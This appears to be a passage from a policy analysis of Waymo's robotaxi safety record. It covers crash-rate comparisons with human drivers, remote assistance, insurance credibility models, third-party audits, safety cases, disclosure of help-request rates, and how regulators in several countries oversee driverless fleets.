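| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction |
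|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |

Luck can't explain the gap, even with a count as small as three. The fleet's long-run average over this distance could plausibly be up to about nine such crashes, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The count could rise a little, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. In its February letter to Senator Markey, the company reported a 90% reduction over its first 127 million miles.

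The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, applied this method to 56.7 million miles and passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

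That study is part of Waymo's own research, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Insurance claims are another check. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites work by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers in the same areas, and the gap was nearly as large for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

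The argument is particularly strong for remote assistance. Waymo does not disclose how often its cars request help, but if they did so as often as Cruise's, about once every 4.5 miles, they sent about 60 million requests over this distance. Even if wrong answers had caused all three serious crashes, that would be one crash for every 20 million requests. At one request every 50 miles, it would be one for every 1.8 million. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, using a broader definition of "serious", and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

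Some critics object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and exhausted ones. A taxi passenger might care more about how Waymo compares with other taxis. According to a report by Impact NYC, Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) rejects this claim. Waymo's own figures also make it hard to believe. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or about one every 90 million miles, and New York's for-hire drivers would need an even lower rate for the claim to be true.

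*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers "We Don't Know", which is right for deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, human drivers would have only three or four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes. The evidence on injuries on city streets is much better than Zipper's answer implies.

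### Harm that is not a crash

Crash figures leave out events such as a delayed ambulance or an illegally passed school bus. Waymo's figure for serious crashes improved from 90% to 95% while its cars blocked traffic in San Francisco during the blackout and kept passing stopped school buses.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts a crash only if there was contact with the Waymo car, since police records treat human drivers the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it also excludes the San Francisco moped crash from the company's crash rate, even though that crash is one of the few known cases that involve a remote agent's mistake.

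Waymo points out that its totals include crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi stopped in the road. This is a good reply to the worry that the totals miss collisions caused by stopped cars. But the reduction is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, the broader category. Waymo's cars were in 88 such crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than expected from human drivers, compared with a 96% reduction at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

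This larger share of rear-end crashes doesn't mean that they have become more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares types of crash across all companies that report to NHTSA, explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share when its rate falls by more than the total. Here, the rate of rear-end crashes fell by less than the total, so their share grew. To find out how many of them followed an unnecessary stop, an analyst would have to read the individual reports alongside the remote assistance logs.

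Rare events that affect a whole fleet need a different calculation. Waymo's statistics treat crashes as independent, so millions of ordinary miles provide strong evidence about ordinary driving. For city-wide power cuts, the sample size is the number of power cuts, and more miles on ordinary days don't increase it. If a fleet has been through three power cuts without a serious injury, the chance of a serious injury in the next could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

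### Whether a past rate carries over

An official in a new city would learn more from Waymo's own injury-crash rate than from its percentage reduction relative to human drivers, because the percentage depends heavily on how often local people crash. Waymo's rate varies fairly little among its five areas, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles.

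Five similar rates are some evidence that a sixth will be similar. But by July 2026, the public could use Waymo in more than ten cities, and the comparison covers none of the newer ones. It also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts raised a related limit, that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a new city. They use a credibility weight, *Z*, which is the share of an estimate that comes from the city's own record. The rest comes from the average of all cities. In the simplest form of Jang's model,

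*Z* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + 1),

where *n* is the number of crashes in the city and τ² measures how much the underlying rates differ between cities. If τ² is 0.02, a city with 50 crashes has a weight of one half. A city that has just opened has no crashes, so its weight is zero and its estimate depends entirely on other places.

Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. Each city's own record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the pooled record, even in cities where Waymo had driven for years. The model can also give more weight to cities with similar roads, but Jang calculates that it would take data from about twelve cities to detect whether this improves the predictions.

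Waymo combines all its software releases in its comparison because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Researchers also combine versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. The combined data can show whether the cars have been safer overall, but the average can hide a fault in the newest release. Jang calls each release a "discontinuous change in the insured risk" and includes a separate term for the software version.

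Neither Jang's model nor Waymo's comparison shows whether safety results would hold at another staffing ratio. The model has no term for remote support, and the comparison doesn't separate periods with different ratios of vehicles to agents. Suppose a company doubled the number of cars per agent and injury crashes rose by 20%. At Waymo's rate and four million miles a week, the average would rise from about 2.7 injury crashes a week to 3.2. Analysts would need about a year and a half of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then, the software and the cities would have changed, and the ratio probably would have changed again.

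Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and its operations. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that this process works. Evidence that the whole operation is safe must therefore include evidence for the process itself.

### What the auditors checked

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited two of its programmes over several months. For remote assistance, the auditors reviewed policies, training and cybersecurity, and spent several days watching operations at a centre. They also checked that the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo (2025) says the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices follow the AVSC best practice.

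This is stronger evidence than a company's word, because outsiders saw agents at work and would probably not have passed a training programme that existed only on paper. But conforming to a best practice does not show that the error rate is low. Waymo's announcement does not include how many answers the auditors reviewed, how many were wrong or how long cars waited. On 20 December agents fell behind during the San Francisco blackout, and on 12 January an agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus. A company could have both failures and still conform if its training, definitions and procedures match the best practice.

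Developers wrote the best practice, as industry often does with technical standards because its engineers know the systems best. Aurora, which led the work on the definitions, says its own operation also conforms. The best practice is based on the assumption that remote assistance is not safety-critical, and an auditor who checks conformity has no reason to test that assumption. Koopman, who disputes the assumption, says the guidance "needs a lot of work" and proposes his six roles as a starting point for an SAE standard.

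TÜV SÜD's other audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and compared the process with another AVSC best practice and with the international standard ISO 15026-2, which sets out what such an argument must contain and how its parts fit together. Passing the audit shows that Waymo has an orderly way to build and review its argument, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is strong enough.

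### What a safety case for the whole service would contain

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, covers more than the vehicle. A developer who follows it must also address the people who interact with the system, its data links, maintenance, software changes and the rest of its working life. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and leaves the developer to argue what is acceptable. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the claims in the developer's argument are still true.

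A safety case of this kind could cover changes that a crash rate misses. For example, a developer might claim that a power cut will not leave robotaxis blocking a district. It would argue that agents can answer every confirmation request within 30 seconds, and support this with a load test. It would also state its assumptions, such as no more than 280 cars in the district and at least 28 agents available to them. If the district's fleet grew to 400 cars, the first assumption would be false and the developer would have to repeat the test before the next power cut.

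The indicator for this claim would be the longest wait during small outages. If waits exceeded 30 seconds during an outage affecting only a few streets, engineers would know the claim was wrong months before a substation fire. The weakness is that the company chooses the claims. A company that regards its agents as advisers with no part in safety may never write a claim about their wrong answers, and a reviewer has to notice the omission.

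### Why the companies keep the frequency of help secret

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to say how often their vehicles receive remote help. The table lists the reasons they gave.

| Company | Reason |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are commercially sensitive |
| May Mobility | The rate changes quickly, and companies have no standard way to count, so figures could mislead |
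| Motional | None given; it describes how the mix of requests has changed |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | The answer would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | Competitors would learn about its engineering progress and plans for growth |
| Zoox | None given |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that companies that make bold claims about autonomy and safety owe the public this figure. It considers Tesla's failure to disclose it especially worrying because Tesla's agents can drive the cars remotely. Its report also suggests that frequent help would undermine claims that the cars are autonomous. That inference is weaker, since some requests for help come from caution rather than need.

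May Mobility's objection is the best in the table. One company might count every request and another only those an agent answers, and the second would look more capable. A regulator could solve this with a common definition, as police forces did for crashes. The security objection is harder to accept for a fleet-wide average, because an attacker would learn nothing from it about passwords or networks. Competitors would learn something, but Cruise published its rate in 2023, and Waymo has disclosed its fleet size, mileage and number of agents.

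Pressure to reduce requests for remote assistance can make cars less cautious, so the request rate is useful only when reported with mistakes and missed requests. A regulator could limit the commercial harm of disclosure by collecting all of this data in confidence and publishing annual figures for each company.

### Measures that would tell outsiders something

Workload and normal waiting times would show whether a company has enough agents for an ordinary day. The measures below cover what those figures and the crash rate leave out.

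| Measure | How a company could obtain it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time under load | Replay the requests from the worst hour on record, scaled up to the current fleet, against current staffing | Whether the fleet has outgrown its support |
| Wrong answers, by type of question | Have reviewers check a random sample without seeing the agent's answer | How reliable agents are on signals, gestures and paths |
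| Share of wrong answers that the vehicle rejected | Use the same sample, and give deliberately wrong answers on a closed course | How well the vehicle's own check works |
| Missed requests | Search random trips in which the car did not send a request | Whether a falling request rate means better driving |
| Minutes of blocked road per 1,000 miles | Combine vehicle logs with city and emergency records | Harm to other traffic without a crash |
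| Faults in released cars | Have a second team inspect a random sample of cars that the depot has passed | How much the normal inspection misses |

The third measure would settle much of the dispute over whether remote agents only advise. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but none gave a figure for how often they do. Suppose agents give 100,000 answers a week, and reviewers check 5,000 and find 25 wrong answers, 20 of which the vehicle refused. At that rate, agents give about 500 wrong answers a week. Vehicles refuse about 80% of them and act on the other 100 or so.

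With only 25 wrong answers in the sample, the share that the vehicle accepts could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. On a closed course, engineers could narrow this range by giving the vehicle as many wrong answers as they like without endangering anyone. They should report the result separately for each type of question, because an average would hide differences between types. For example, a vehicle that refuses every path with an obstacle in it might still accept half of the wrong answers about traffic lights.

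### Regulators as the top layer of control

Regulators can act on a whole service at once, but they can cause harm by acting too late or by suspending a service needlessly. California's DMV left Cruise's permit in force for three weeks after the dragging because it had an incomplete account. If a needless suspension led human drivers to replace a week of Waymo's driving, about four million miles, there would be roughly 12 more injury crashes, based on the company's figures. A regulator therefore needs feedback good enough to avoid both mistakes.

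| Place | Main lever over remote and fleet operations | A case where it would help or fall short |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permits tied to approved conditions, and emergency orders to avoid an area | Could keep cars away from a fire, but would not move one that is already stuck there |
| Germany | A required technical supervisor, and inspection duties for the vehicle's keeper | Would make someone responsible for faults such as a sensor knocked out of line |
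| United Kingdom | A licensed operator, and criminal penalties for hiding safety information | Would apply to reports like Cruise's that leave out a dragging |
| China | A limit on vehicles per remote safety officer | Would shorten a queue, but not help cars that lose their connection |
| US federal government | Recalls, crash reports, and conditions on exemptions | Changed Waymo's software, but collects little on blocked streets |

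California regulates daily operations most directly. Its rules for driverless testing require training for remote operators, which Zoox says it provides. Nuro reports that the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. Expanding a service can also trigger a review. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the company had to submit a new passenger safety plan to the Public Utilities Commission after the DMV approved a larger operating domain in November 2025. Neither agency limits how long a car may wait for a response when it requests remote help.

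Since July 2026, state law has allowed police to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, so the violation can be recorded even though there is no driver to ticket. Another new power lets emergency officials send a company the boundaries of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

Germany's 2021 law defines the remote person's job as that of a technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and can switch off its automated driving. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and the supervisor doesn't have to watch it continuously. This role resembles the one American companies describe for their agents, but German law treats it as a condition of safe operation. The law also requires the vehicle's keeper to maintain it, so depot work falls under the same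 rules. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during a journey. This puts the duty on a company with the money to hire more agents, which fits Koopman's advice against blaming individuals. The Act also aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's published comparison uses average drivers, so it would not directly show whether its vehicles meet that standard. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

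China's transport ministry took a simpler approach. Its December 2023 trial guidelines call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Under that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 cars, instead of about 70. The rule is easy to check and leaves a large reserve of staff. In the invented blackout district, 400 cars would have 133 agents, enough to answer a request at every junction without a lasting queue.

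A fixed ratio also removes a reason to improve, because a company whose cars need half as much help must still employ as many people per car. The ratio did not help the stranded passengers in Wuhan reach anyone either. A limit on waiting times in a specified emergency would be a better rule. For example, a regulator could require companies to answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds when a third of a city's traffic lights are out. Companies could then employ more agents, reduce the number of requests or run fewer cars, and prove in a test that they meet the limit.

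The US federal government has no standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, as it did for Zoox, but those conditions do not apply to companies whose cars need no exemption. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in the House in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. Its effect on remote operations would depend on whether the safety case had to cover more than the vehicle.

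Congress or NHTSA could make smaller changes sooner by requiring companies to report their monthly mileage by city and to list in each crash report any remote instruction the vehicle received in the minute before the crash. IIHS concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a reliable crash rate for Waymo but for hardly any other company. If remote instructions had to be reported, the company would have had to include the agent's command in its report on the San Francisco moped crash.
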